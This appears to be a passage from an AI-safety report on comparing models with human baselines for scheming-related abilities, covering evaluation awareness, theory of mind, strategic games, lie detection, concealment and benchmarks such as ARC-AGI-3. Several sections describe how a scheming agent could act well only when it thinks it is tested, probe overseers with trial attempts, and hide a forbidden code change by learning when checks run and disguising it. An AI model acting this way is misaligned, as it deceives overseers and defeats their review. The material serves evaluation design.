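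Some of his evidence is informal. He once gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of sums, each with 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working until he came back. They were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. In a variation, volunteers had to tear up each sheet after finishing it, and they still carried on for hours. They told him afterwards that they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar. Each group had only three or four people.

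Orne ran a more formal experiment on sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours with almost nothing to see or hear, but he left out the deprivation itself. His volunteers sat alone for four hours in a well-lit room with iced water and a sandwich. One group signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button. Orne told ten others that they were only a control group and gave them no button. The groups differed in the direction he had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, though only six differences passed even a lenient test of significance. Clues about what to expect had been enough to produce some of the effects that researchers had attributed to deprivation.

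Orne suspected that very obvious clues to an experiment's purpose can push volunteers away from the expected behaviour, because they then take extra care to be honest. He also thought that volunteers often hide what they have guessed, since admitting it could make their results useless, and that experimenters are happy not to press them. So people who recognise the point of a test may change their behaviour in either direction and then deny having recognised it, without meaning any harm. Evaluation awareness in a model is therefore not by itself evidence of scheming.

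Orne didn't measure how often people can tell a test from real life, so his work doesn't supply a human baseline. AwarenessBench seems to have one. Respondents read a piece of text and identify which stage of a model's development or use it comes from, such as training, testing or real use. This is the only ability on which the median model beat the people. But people don't go through these stages, so the questions weren't about their own experience. Classifying a piece of text is also easier than noticing in the middle of a job that the job is a test.

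Even a schemer that is very good at recognising tests could still give itself away over repeated testing. Suppose an agent behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested and misbehaves otherwise. If it has a 95% chance of recognising each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of misbehaving in at least one. If it has a 99% chance of recognising each test, the risk is still 18%.

But a patient agent could behave well unless it was certain that it was in real use. If it could be certain in only one session in a thousand, it would look almost completely ignorant on a test of evaluation awareness and would probably score below any human group, but over a million sessions it would have a thousand safe opportunities to misbehave. The risk depends on whether real use ever contains a clue that the tests lack, and a developer can reduce such clues by building tests from records of real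 work.

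## How well people reason strategically and conceal things, and how models compare

A scheming model that knows its own situation must also work out what its overseers believe, predict what they will do, and mislead them. Psychologists and economists have collected many human scores on all three tasks. These scores are awkward to use as thresholds, though, because they change with the wording of the question, the skill of the opponent and the length of the encounter.

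### Working out what others believe

Psychologists call the ability to track other people's thoughts theory of mind. In a standard test, a character leaves the room, someone moves an object while he is away, and the respondent has to say where he will look for it. The right answer is the object's original place, so respondents have to set aside their own knowledge that it was moved.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared people and three language models on this test and four others, which covered irony, hints, social blunders (faux pas) and short stories about more complicated states of mind. About 50 people took each test, and each model took it in 15 separate chats. The models are long out of date, but the researchers gave people and models the same items and marked their answers by the same rules.

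| Test | GPT-4 compared with people | GPT-3.5 compared with people | LLaMA2-70B compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Level | Level | Level |
| Irony | Above | Below | Below |
| Hints | Above | Level | Below |
| Strange stories | Above | Level | Below |
| Faux pas | Below | Below | Above |

The false-belief test can't rank people and models against each other, because they all got nearly everything right. The differences in faux pas scores mostly aren't real. In one story, a woman calls her friend's curtains horrible, and the respondent has to say whether she knew they were new. The right answer in every story is that the speaker didn't know. GPT-4 usually replied that the story gave too little information to be sure. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. Their follow-up tests also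 suggested that LLaMA2 tended to answer that the speaker didn't know whatever the story said, which is always correct on the original test.

Both errors would matter for a threshold. LLaMA2's above-human score overstated the ability relevant to scheming. GPT-4's below-human score understated it, because a schemer can act on what its overseer probably believes without stating it as a fact.

Other researchers had found that small changes to the false-belief story, such as making the container transparent, made models fail. Some took this as a sign that the models had no real theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues saw the same failures in the GPT models, but they also gave the altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Without those human results, a developer could easily have concluded that the models were far below human level.

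A model might also answer questions about such stories from patterns in the wording. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a study that used a language model's word probabilities to check whether patterns in language could explain people's answers to a false-belief task. If these patterns can explain most of the answers, a high score is weaker evidence that the respondent tracks beliefs, and a developer has less reason to expect the same performance in an unfamiliar workplace.

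Respondents to a story are also only spectators, whereas a schemer takes part and has to deal with people who react. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore compared people with newer models in games against an opponent, in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. Their results are easier to follow after an explanation of a simpler game, which economists have used for thirty years to measure how many steps ahead people think.

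### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average. A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and chooses 33. A player who expects the others to reason that far chooses 22, and one more step gives 15. In general, a player who reasons k steps ahead chooses

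50 × (2/3)^k

which gets closer and closer to 0. If everyone chose 0, nobody could gain by changing, and no other number has this property. Game theorists call such a choice an equilibrium.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), 67 students played for a prize of 20 German marks, about $13. Their first guesses averaged 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Two years later, the economist Richard Thaler ran the game in the *Financial Times*, with flights to New York or Chicago as the prize. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) reports that the newspaper's readers guessed 18.91 on average. The table shows how far the guess at each level of reasoning would have been from two-thirds of the average in each group.

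| Steps of reasoning | Guess | Distance from the target among students (24.5) | Distance from the target among *Financial Times* readers (12.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25.5 | 37.4 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 8.8 | 20.7 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 14.6 | 2.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 24.5 | 12.6 |

Among the students, someone who had worked out the equilibrium and played it would have missed by almost as much as someone who picked 50 without thinking. Two steps of reasoning worked best in that group, and three worked best among the newspaper readers. Ranking people by depth of reasoning would therefore give quite a different order from ranking them by results, and the ranking by results would change with the other players. A developer can't set a threshold at the 90th percentile of strategic reasoning without specifying the opponents. A scheming agent's opponents are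 its overseers, so the threshold would again depend on the overseer.

Nagel and colleagues looked at 50 comments from readers of a German science magazine who had described the equilibrium. Of these readers, 29 chose a higher number because they expected others not to reason all the way to it. Most of the 29 chose numbers below 10, but the winning number was 14.7, so they had not allowed enough for other people's limits.

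A different group did better by experimenting. Before entering the magazine's contest, 21 readers tried the game out, for instance on friends or a school class. Half of them then chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. The winning number fell in that range in all three newspaper and magazine contests. One of the 21 ran an online contest with 150 people, got a winning number of 14.81, and entered 14.2. An agent that can make harmless trial attempts and see which ones its overseers notice could gain in the same way, and it might then need very little depth of reasoning.

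Feedback helps too. Nagel had each group play four rounds and announced the results after each one. In one session the median guess fell from 35 to 3. Yet the most common depth of reasoning stayed at about two steps, counted from the previous round's average. People were learning about one another more than they were thinking further ahead, so a first-round baseline will understate what experienced people can do.

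### Models in the guessing game

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, put the game to five models, asking each of them 50 times, and compared the answers with those of the people in the original experiments. They also repeated the test with a paraphrased prompt. These are the results for the version that copies Nagel's, with the distance from her students' target worked out from the average guess:

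| Player | Average guess | Distance from the students' target (24.5) | Average guess, paraphrased prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 36.7 | 12.2 | |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 2.2 | 33.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 2.5 | 18.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 8.3 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 21.7 | 6.6 |

Every model guessed lower than the students, so all of them look better than people when scored on depth of reasoning, and Llama looks best. But Llama's typical guess would have lost to the average student's. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to assume more sophisticated opponents than human players do.

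The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and education as its opponents, which could be taken as an instruction to play like a student. The paraphrase alone moved GPT-4o mini from 22 to 34, a difference of one step of reasoning, so here too how a model compares with people depends on how the question is asked.

Models adjust their guesses to their opponents. Gemini's average guess was 0.4 when the prompt described the opponents as people with high scores on a test of reflective thinking, and 24.9 when it described them as people with low scores.

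In the two-player version of the game, a player who chooses 0 can't lose. If the players choose a and b, the target is two-thirds of their average, or (a + b)/3. That is always below the midpoint between the two choices, so the lower number wins. In an earlier experiment that Alekseenko and colleagues cite, only 10% of students and 37% of professionals at academic conferences chose 0. Against a first-year student, the models' average choices ranged from 18.7 to 26.0. They would have beaten the average student, who chose 35.6, without having found the argument for choosing 0. So even in this simple game, "human-level" could mean either beating typical people or recognizing that 0 can't lose, as about a third of the experts did.

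Not every study has found models ahead. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports that its model-based players reasoned between zero and one step, less than people did in earlier experiments. The choice of model may explain some of the disagreement. When Alekseenko and colleagues gave Nagel's version to Llama models of different sizes, the three smallest averaged between 39 and 53, while the largest averaged 18.

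Most of this research asks a model for a number and compares it with a human average. *BehaviorBench* (2026) instead scores models on how well they would do against real people's recorded play. It notes that most earlier work had models play other models, which is a poor guide to how they would do against human overseers.

Those overseers will have expectations of the model. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played the guessing game knowing that their opponents were ChatGPT and Claude. They expected rational play, but early versions of both models had chosen 50. A reviewer this wrong about a model's behavior could easily look for the wrong kind of trick.

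### Outguessing an inspector

One of Sohail and colleagues' games resembles the situation of a schemer and its overseer. An employee decides each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does well by anticipating the employer, which was a program that adapted to the employee's choices and to how the employee was likely to respond. Sohail and colleagues had 67 people play 150 rounds as the employee, and ran each model about 50 times or more. In some runs, they told the model to predict the employer's choice and used that prediction to select the model's move.

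| Employee | Average payoff | Average payoff when predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27.2 | |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5, which already reasons before it answers, didn't differ significantly from people. GPT-4.1 did far worse than people when it didn't predict first, but the difference was no longer significant when it did.

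Better predictions can't explain all of the improvement, because only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, yet both earned more. Some of the gain probably came from becoming less predictable. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek had shirked in nearly 99% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 95%, a pattern that an employer who adapts can easily exploit.

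A player can also know what someone will do without acting on that knowledge. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (preprint 2023, journal version 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game in which two partners prefer different outings but would rather go together than alone. People often settle this by taking turns. GPT-4 didn't adapt to a partner that took turns, even though it could predict the partner's choices. It coordinated better when the researchers made it state a prediction before each move.

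In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player betrayed it once. It did cooperate again when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes. In this version of the study, GPT-4 played only against other models and simple programmed strategies, so the results provide no human baseline. They suggest that a test of strategic reasoning should record what a model does, since a model may answer every question about its opponent correctly and still play badly.

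Sohail and colleagues' other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. People did slightly worse against programs that reasoned further ahead, while GPT-5 did better. The researchers fitted a model of reasoning to the choices and classified 174 of 188 GPT-5 players at the deepest level, compared with 80 of 184 people.

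However, people had at most three seconds for each choice and had to remember the game's history, while GPT-5 received it in writing. As in the persuasion study, differences in working conditions could explain some of the model's lead. People given a notepad and a minute per move might well catch up.

People also varied a great deal, while runs of the same model closely resembled one another. An average therefore describes GPT-5 fairly well, but some people played much better than the human average. The people in the two games were also young, with an average age of 24. "Level with people" in the inspection game means level with the average of 67 such players, and Google's "top human-level" would be a much harder standard.

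Smaller models may not adapt during a game at all. Teo (2026) tested six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 in a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. In one game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and can put some in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so contributing benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. People usually start by giving about half and then give less as they see others holding back. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size, and they kept contributing in the last round, when other players can no longer reciprocate. Teo reports that a comparison of 25 models did find cooperation collapsing in the last round of finite games.

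### How often people catch lies

In a typical lie-detection experiment, someone makes a statement and a judge decides on the spot whether it is true. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

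Judges believe the average person's lies 53% of the time and ordinary truths 61% of the time. An AI system whose lies looked exactly like those truths would therefore be believed only eight percentage points more often than the average human liar, and a developer would need about 600 independent judgements each of AI and human lies to detect the difference reliably. Matching people's ability to lie in a brief encounter is a low bar, because judges detect so few lies that it takes hardly any skill to be believed about half the time.

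Some liars do better than 61%. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that judges believed credible-looking liars more often than truthful people who looked less credible. Bond summarized this as "deception judgments depend more on the liar than the judge". But looking credible isn't necessarily a skill, since baby-faced people seem honest whether or not they are. The top of the human range in these experiments partly reflects physical appearance, which a coding agent doesn't have, so it would be a strange threshold for software.

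If the accuracy of lie detection depends less on the person judging than on the liar, hiring better judges won't help much. Professional experience doesn't seem to help either, since police officers and court judges do no better than students. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers two explanations, that people look for the wrong signs or that lies give off few reliable ones. A developer could correct the first problem by training its reviewers, but if lies give off few reliable signs, reviewers need other evidence, such as logs.

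The same analysis found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). Language models write fluently and rarely sound flustered, so human reviewers may suspect a lying model less than they would a nervous colleague, though that would need testing.

False alarms are a further difficulty. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 statements at a company are lies, and its staff judge them as accurately as the people in these experiments. They would catch 47 of the lies but wrongly judge 3,861 truthful statements to be lies, so only about 1% of their accusations would be correct. No organisation could act on suspicions that unreliable, so oversight at work has to rely on something other than people's impressions of who is lying.

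### Bargaining and bluffing

Negotiation and hidden-role games come closer to deception with a purpose, because players gain by misleading others. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) had 60 crowdworkers negotiate with trained models over how to divide a set of items, in 1,175 conversations. The workers earned 20 cents for each point they scored, which gave them a reason to bargain hard. Hiding what one wants would matter most in the version where one side's gain is the other's loss, but the researchers left that version out because the models played it badly.

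A negotiation score also mixes concealment with other skills. A player can get a good deal by being stubborn, by proposing sensible trades or by hiding a preference. To measure concealment separately, a researcher could ask each person afterwards to guess what the other side had wanted most. If people guessed a model's top preference correctly less often than another person's, the model would be better at hiding it, regardless of who got the better deal.

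Hidden-role games measure concealment more directly, but Engels and colleagues used only AI players in their Mafia games. A human baseline would need people and models to play together without knowing which players were human. Scores would also need to be adjusted for the number of suspects. In a six-player game with one hidden role, each of the other players has five suspects, so random accusations are right 20% of the time. A player whom the others identify half the time is therefore hiding badly, even though judges in an ordinary lie-detection experiment would be right half the time by guessing.

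### Keeping something hidden for months

The judges in Bond and DePaulo's studies worked in real time with no special aids. An overseer at work can read the records, ask a colleague or return to the question next week, and a lie has to fit with later accounts. That makes long concealment harder than a single lie. But the experimental judges knew they were looking for lies, while most people at work aren't looking for them.

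The single-encounter figure doesn't show which effect is larger. Suppose that keeping a secret means getting through ten conversations, each with a different judge, and that the average liar gets past a judge 53% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting through all ten is about 0.2%. But if some liars look honest to everyone and the rest look honest to nobody, 53% of liars will get through any number of conversations. An ordinary lie-detection experiment would give the same result in both cases. Bond's remark about liars and judges suggests that the second case is closer to the truth, though surely too extreme. The typical workplace fraud lasted a year, so either many fraudsters are consistently believable or hardly anyone questions them.

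Long concealment also takes abilities that a short test doesn't measure: remembering who has heard which story, keeping the records consistent with it, and stopping when someone becomes suspicious. An agent that played like Teo's models, which kept to one approach whatever the others did, would probably be bad at the last of these. GPT-5 did adjust to its opponents in rock-paper-scissors, but it played 40 rounds against a program with a fixed depth of reasoning, which is very different from a reviewer who gradually becomes suspicious.

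A developer could get a baseline that matches the danger by lengthening the code-review trial to several weeks and asking engineers, and then the model, to keep a harmless but forbidden change hidden in a test copy of its code. The developer should record both whether anyone found each change and how long it stayed hidden, because two groups with the same final detection rate could have had very different amounts of time to do damage. Any change still hidden when the trial ends should count as lasting at least until then, since dropping these changes would remove the best human concealers from the baseline.

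## Where an uneven capability profile makes human comparison misleading

Suppose the engineers and the model in the code-review trial keep their forbidden changes hidden for the same length of time. The developer still can't conclude that the model is as dangerous as an engineer. The model may be far better at finding out how the review works and far worse at noticing that a reviewer has grown suspicious. It may also be able to submit a thousand changes while an engineer writes one. With people, a score on one of these abilities is a rough guide to the others. A model's capability profile can be much more uneven, so a model that matches an engineer's score can be much more or less dangerous than the engineer.

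Some low scores in a profile may not reflect weak abilities, because a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Failing for irrelevant reasons

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes competence, which is what a creature or machine knows, from performance, which is how it behaves in a particular test. Babies, for example, know something about gravity but can't control their hands well enough to show it, so they drop their toys. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, apparently surprised.

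A fair test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may not have the right vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a human language.

Firestone collects cases in which fairer conditions shrank the difference between people and image-recognition systems. One system confidently labelled a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls as a crossword puzzle, but it had to pick from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "some black and white bars". When people had to choose from the same labels, they agreed with such systems more often than chance would predict. In another case, researchers had fooled systems with changes to pictures that were too small for people to see. They then put a simulated human retina in front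 of the systems. The changes that still fooled the systems, such as one that made a cat look like a dog, also fooled people who saw the picture briefly.

These experiments help researchers find out whether people and machines see alike. To assess a model against a safety threshold, a developer should let it work as it would in use. The developer doesn't need to impose human limits on the model but must remove any obstacle that exists only in the test.

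Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" (in the sense of overlooking something) for the assumption that a language model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. Their clearest example concerns sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where "are" must agree with "keys". Researchers found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. Lampinen (2023) pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the models' prompt, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had faced.

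It isn't always obvious which obstacles are irrelevant. Language models can solve puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver has to change another in the same way, but they do worse when researchers shuffle the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as Python. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

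A developer can avoid most of this dispute by asking whether the agent will face the same obstacle in deployment. A coding agent can normally run Python, so a test without it would understate what the agent can do. The risk is the same whether or not counting is part of "real" analogical reasoning.

Limits on computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big. With only a few internal processing steps, the model ranked "jars" above the right answer, "glow sticks", but the same model ranked "glow sticks" higher when it had more steps. A developer that saves money by limiting how long a model can reason may therefore record a weakness that a customer with a larger budget won't see.

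Researchers trained small models on a type of arithmetic and found that the models had developed a general method well before their test scores showed it. Answers memorised earlier in training interfered with the method until further training removed them. Such a model can improve abruptly without learning anything new, and a developer who looked only at its scores would get no warning.

Firestone suggests that people and machines really do differ in judging whether two shapes are the same, which people find trivial. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance on this task, though they could easily tell whether one object touched or enclosed another. People and machines chose between the same two answers, and poor human eyesight couldn't explain why people did better. The result is evidence that those networks, which are now old, had a real weakness, but not that AI will always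 have it.

### Passing by an unfamiliar route

A model can also match people while working in a different way. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that such a model can't really have the ability. They compare a model that has memorised a huge table of sums, and would fail on new ones, with a model that could solve new sums because it has learned a general method of addition that people don't use.

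The same distinction applies to an agent that predicts how its reviewers will respond from patterns in thousands of past reviews, without tracking what they believe. If the patterns also hold for new reviewers, the agent is as dangerous as one that does track beliefs. Replacing the reviewers would help if the patterns hold only for those in its data. A developer can find out which is true by testing the agent on new reviewers, regardless of how the developer thinks people do the task.

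Comparisons can also mislead by measuring animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) calls this "anthropofabulation". In some studies that compared children with chimpanzees, the children sat on the lap of someone they knew, while the chimpanzees faced strangers behind a plastic screen. Buckner argues that critics of AI make a similar mistake when they say that people learn from a single example while machines need millions. A baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles and may replay the experience in sleep, which Buckner thinks could fairly count as tens of thousands of examples.

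That estimate depends on what one counts as an example, so it doesn't prove that people and machines learn equally efficiently. But Buckner's warning applies to phrases like "top human-level stealth". If nobody has measured the best human deceivers, readers will probably imagine a master spy. A model could then exceed what any real employee can do and still seem to fall below human level.

Equal scores can also come from different successes. Suppose there are 100 places in a company's code where someone might hide a harmful change. Engineers can get a change past review in 80 of them, and the model can also do it in 80. If the two sets are unrelated, about 64 places work for both and about 16 work only for the model. The company could close every gap its engineers had found and still leave those 16 open. So when the scores tie, the developer should also compare which attempts succeeded.

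### A plan with three necessary steps

Most harmful plans need several abilities. Suppose an agent has to learn when a check runs, predict what the reviewer will look at, and disguise a change so the reviewer misses it. The plan fails if any step fails. If success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, the plan's chance of success is the three steps' chances multiplied together.

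| | Learn when the check runs | Predict the reviewer | Disguise the change | Average | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 34% |
| Model | 95% | 95% | 30% | 73% | 27% |
| Model with better disguise | 95% | 95% | 70% | 87% | 63% |

The model's average score is higher than people's, but it is less likely to complete the plan. A threshold based on the average would rate it as more dangerous than people, which is wrong for this plan. A threshold that required human-level skill at every step would rate it as safe. That is correct for now, but improving at just one skill would make the model almost twice as likely as people to succeed.

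If the model became perfect at the first two steps, its overall chance of success would rise only from 27% to 30%. Doubling its success rate at disguise, from 30% to 60%, would double its overall chance to 54%. A developer that relies on this model's weakness should therefore focus most of its testing on disguise, and should take little reassurance from a lack of progress on the other steps.

The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful for people. If the same people succeed at every step, up to 70% of people could complete the plan. If the failures are spread across as many people as possible, only 10% could. For the model, the same reasoning gives a range of 20% to 30%. Three separate averages can therefore give a badly wrong human baseline, so the developer should have each person attempt the whole plan.

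The weak step may also be unnecessary. Where nobody reviews changes closely, a plan might need only the first two steps, and the model would succeed 90% of the time, compared with 49% for people. Someone else could also supply the missing skill. If a human accomplice disguised the change at the usual 70% success rate, the model's overall chance would again be 63%. A developer therefore has to say which plans it has considered before it can say that a weakness makes the model safe.

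### How quickly a weakness can close

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares, has a few possible actions, and has to find out what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. An agent that had to discover by trial how its overseers would react would need similar skills, though the games don't test concealment.

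*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, reports that people could solve every game, while the best model scored 0.50% at launch in March 2026. By September, the best score under the foundation's standard conditions was 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The blogger Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* give the scores in between.

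| Model | Standard conditions | With settings from the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch, March 2026) | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

If a developer had argued in March that its models were safe because they couldn't navigate an unfamiliar system, that argument would have stopped holding in less than six months. The change was hard to predict from the early scores, since GPT-5.5 did no better than Opus 4.6.

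Part of this suddenness comes from the scoring. A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes, a, compared with a human baseline, h:

(h / a)²

The score quadruples each time a model halves the number of actions it needs. A model that needs five times as many actions as the baseline scores 4%, one that needs 2.5 times as many scores 16%, and one that needs 1.25 times as many scores 64%. The foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline, so a model that would need six times as many scores zero, the same as one that would never finish. Steady improvement would therefore show up as scores of zero for a while and then a sudden rise. This is a reason to look at the number of actions as well as the score. If a model had come close to finishing in March, that would have been a real warning, but the published scores couldn't have shown it.

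Changing the settings removed some of the weakness without a new model. Under the standard conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran it with two general settings, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised old material instead of cutting it off, and reported a score of 38.3%. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a tripling in its title, so the two scores may come from different sets of games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted settings of this kind because OpenAI hadn't developed them for the test and any customer could use them.

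GPT-6 Astra gained from similar settings, going from 62.7% to 99.9% at a lower cost. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with these settings it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored at maximum effort under the standard conditions. TNW also warns that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% even though the two models had different settings.

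The higher figure matters more for a threshold because a scheming agent would have whatever memory and tools its users gave it. The jump also supports RobotCorp's rule of retesting an agent whenever the software around it changes.

### Eyes, memory or reasoning?

Why the models did so badly in March is still disputed. People see the games as pictures. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several forms. When the model received the picture as a grid of 4,096 numbers, it failed after 200 to 300 actions. It needed 12 to 24 actions with an image, and 12 with an image and a description of the scene. When it could also write programs, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for people.

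Banwait concludes that the model's main problem was perception, not planning. On a harder level, the model again used up all its actions when it had only screenshots, but finished in 6 actions after reading an explanation of what each object did. However, the explanation also supplied the rules that players are supposed to discover, so this second result doesn't separate perception from exploration.

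The ARC Prize Foundation had reached a different view, arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 could cope with the format given the right strategy. In one game, the model went from 0% to 97.1% when it used software that researchers at Duke University had built around it. But the gain didn't transfer to another game, where the model scored 0% with or without the software.

Banwait ran only one trial, on one opening level, which is much weaker evidence than a full set of scores. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because a model may be able to use a grid of numbers with the help of good software and still waste hundreds of actions on it without that help. In either case, a score near zero didn't show how well the model could reason. The developer in the March example would have treated the score as evidence that the model lacked an ability, when part of what it lacked was a picture,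 a memory or a tool that another company could add.

### What "human-level" means in these games

The foundation's claim that people solve 100% of the games is easy to misread. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept a game only if at least two of them finished all its levels. Each game can therefore be solved by some people, but a given person might fail many of them. Alberto writes that people reliably score above 90%, but *ARC-AGI-3* gives no average score for the public to support this.

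The human baseline for each level comes only from people who completed that level. The foundation ranks them by the number of actions they took and uses the middle person's count, or the higher of the two middle counts when an even number of people finished. Suppose four of the ten people finish a level, in 20, 25, 30 and 60 actions, which makes the baseline 30. The foundation caps the score for a level at 115%, so the four would score 115%, 115%, 100% and 25%, and the six who didn't finish would score nothing. The average across all ten would be about 36%.

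A model that took 38 actions would do better than seven of the ten people on this level, but it would score 62%, which looks well short of human performance. Its score also depends on the choice of baseline. At launch, the baseline was the second-best result of the ten people, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. On the invented level, that rule would set the baseline at 25 actions and lower the model's score from 62% to 43%.

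The real scores also changed between the March and April versions of the results. In March, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. In April, Opus led with 0.50%. The new baseline can't be the only reason, because GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, and an easier baseline should have raised its score.

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This presumably refers to the run that scored 99.9%, since a model that efficient could hardly have scored 62.7%. The result is strong evidence that the model learns these games faster than a typical member of the public who can finish them. It doesn't show how the model compares with the best people, because ARC Prize didn't recruit unusually able players and the scoring cap hides how far a model exceeds the baseline, so a threshold at "top human-level" exploration would need a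 different study.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses people as a measuring scale in another way. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

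A horizon of four hours doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, or that it can replace a person for half a day. It means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model has to be more reliable. The gap between the two depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A simple curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, when the 50% horizon is H, is

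1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where a larger b means a steeper fall. The table shows three imaginary models that all have a 50% horizon of four hours.

| Steepness (b) | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 hours | 24 minutes |
| 1 | 1 hour | 2.4 minutes |
| 0.5 | 15 minutes | 1.5 seconds |

The last model is the most uneven. It sometimes completes tasks that would take a person days but can't reliably complete tasks that would take a person half an hour. All three models would be on the same side of a threshold set by the 50% horizon.

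Which horizon matters for safety depends on what happens after a failure. If overseers shut an agent down after one mistake, the relevant horizon for a harmful plan is something like the 99% horizon. If many copies can try and only one has to succeed, even a low success rate may be enough. A model with b = 1 would complete one in ten tasks that take a person 36 hours.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people has the same weakness as other human baselines, because the result depends on which people are timed. If newcomers to a piece of software take five hours over a repair that its regular maintainers finish in one, timing newcomers makes a model's horizon look up to five times as long. The horizon also covers only the kinds of task that were tested, so a long horizon in software is poor evidence that a model can keep up a false story for a week.

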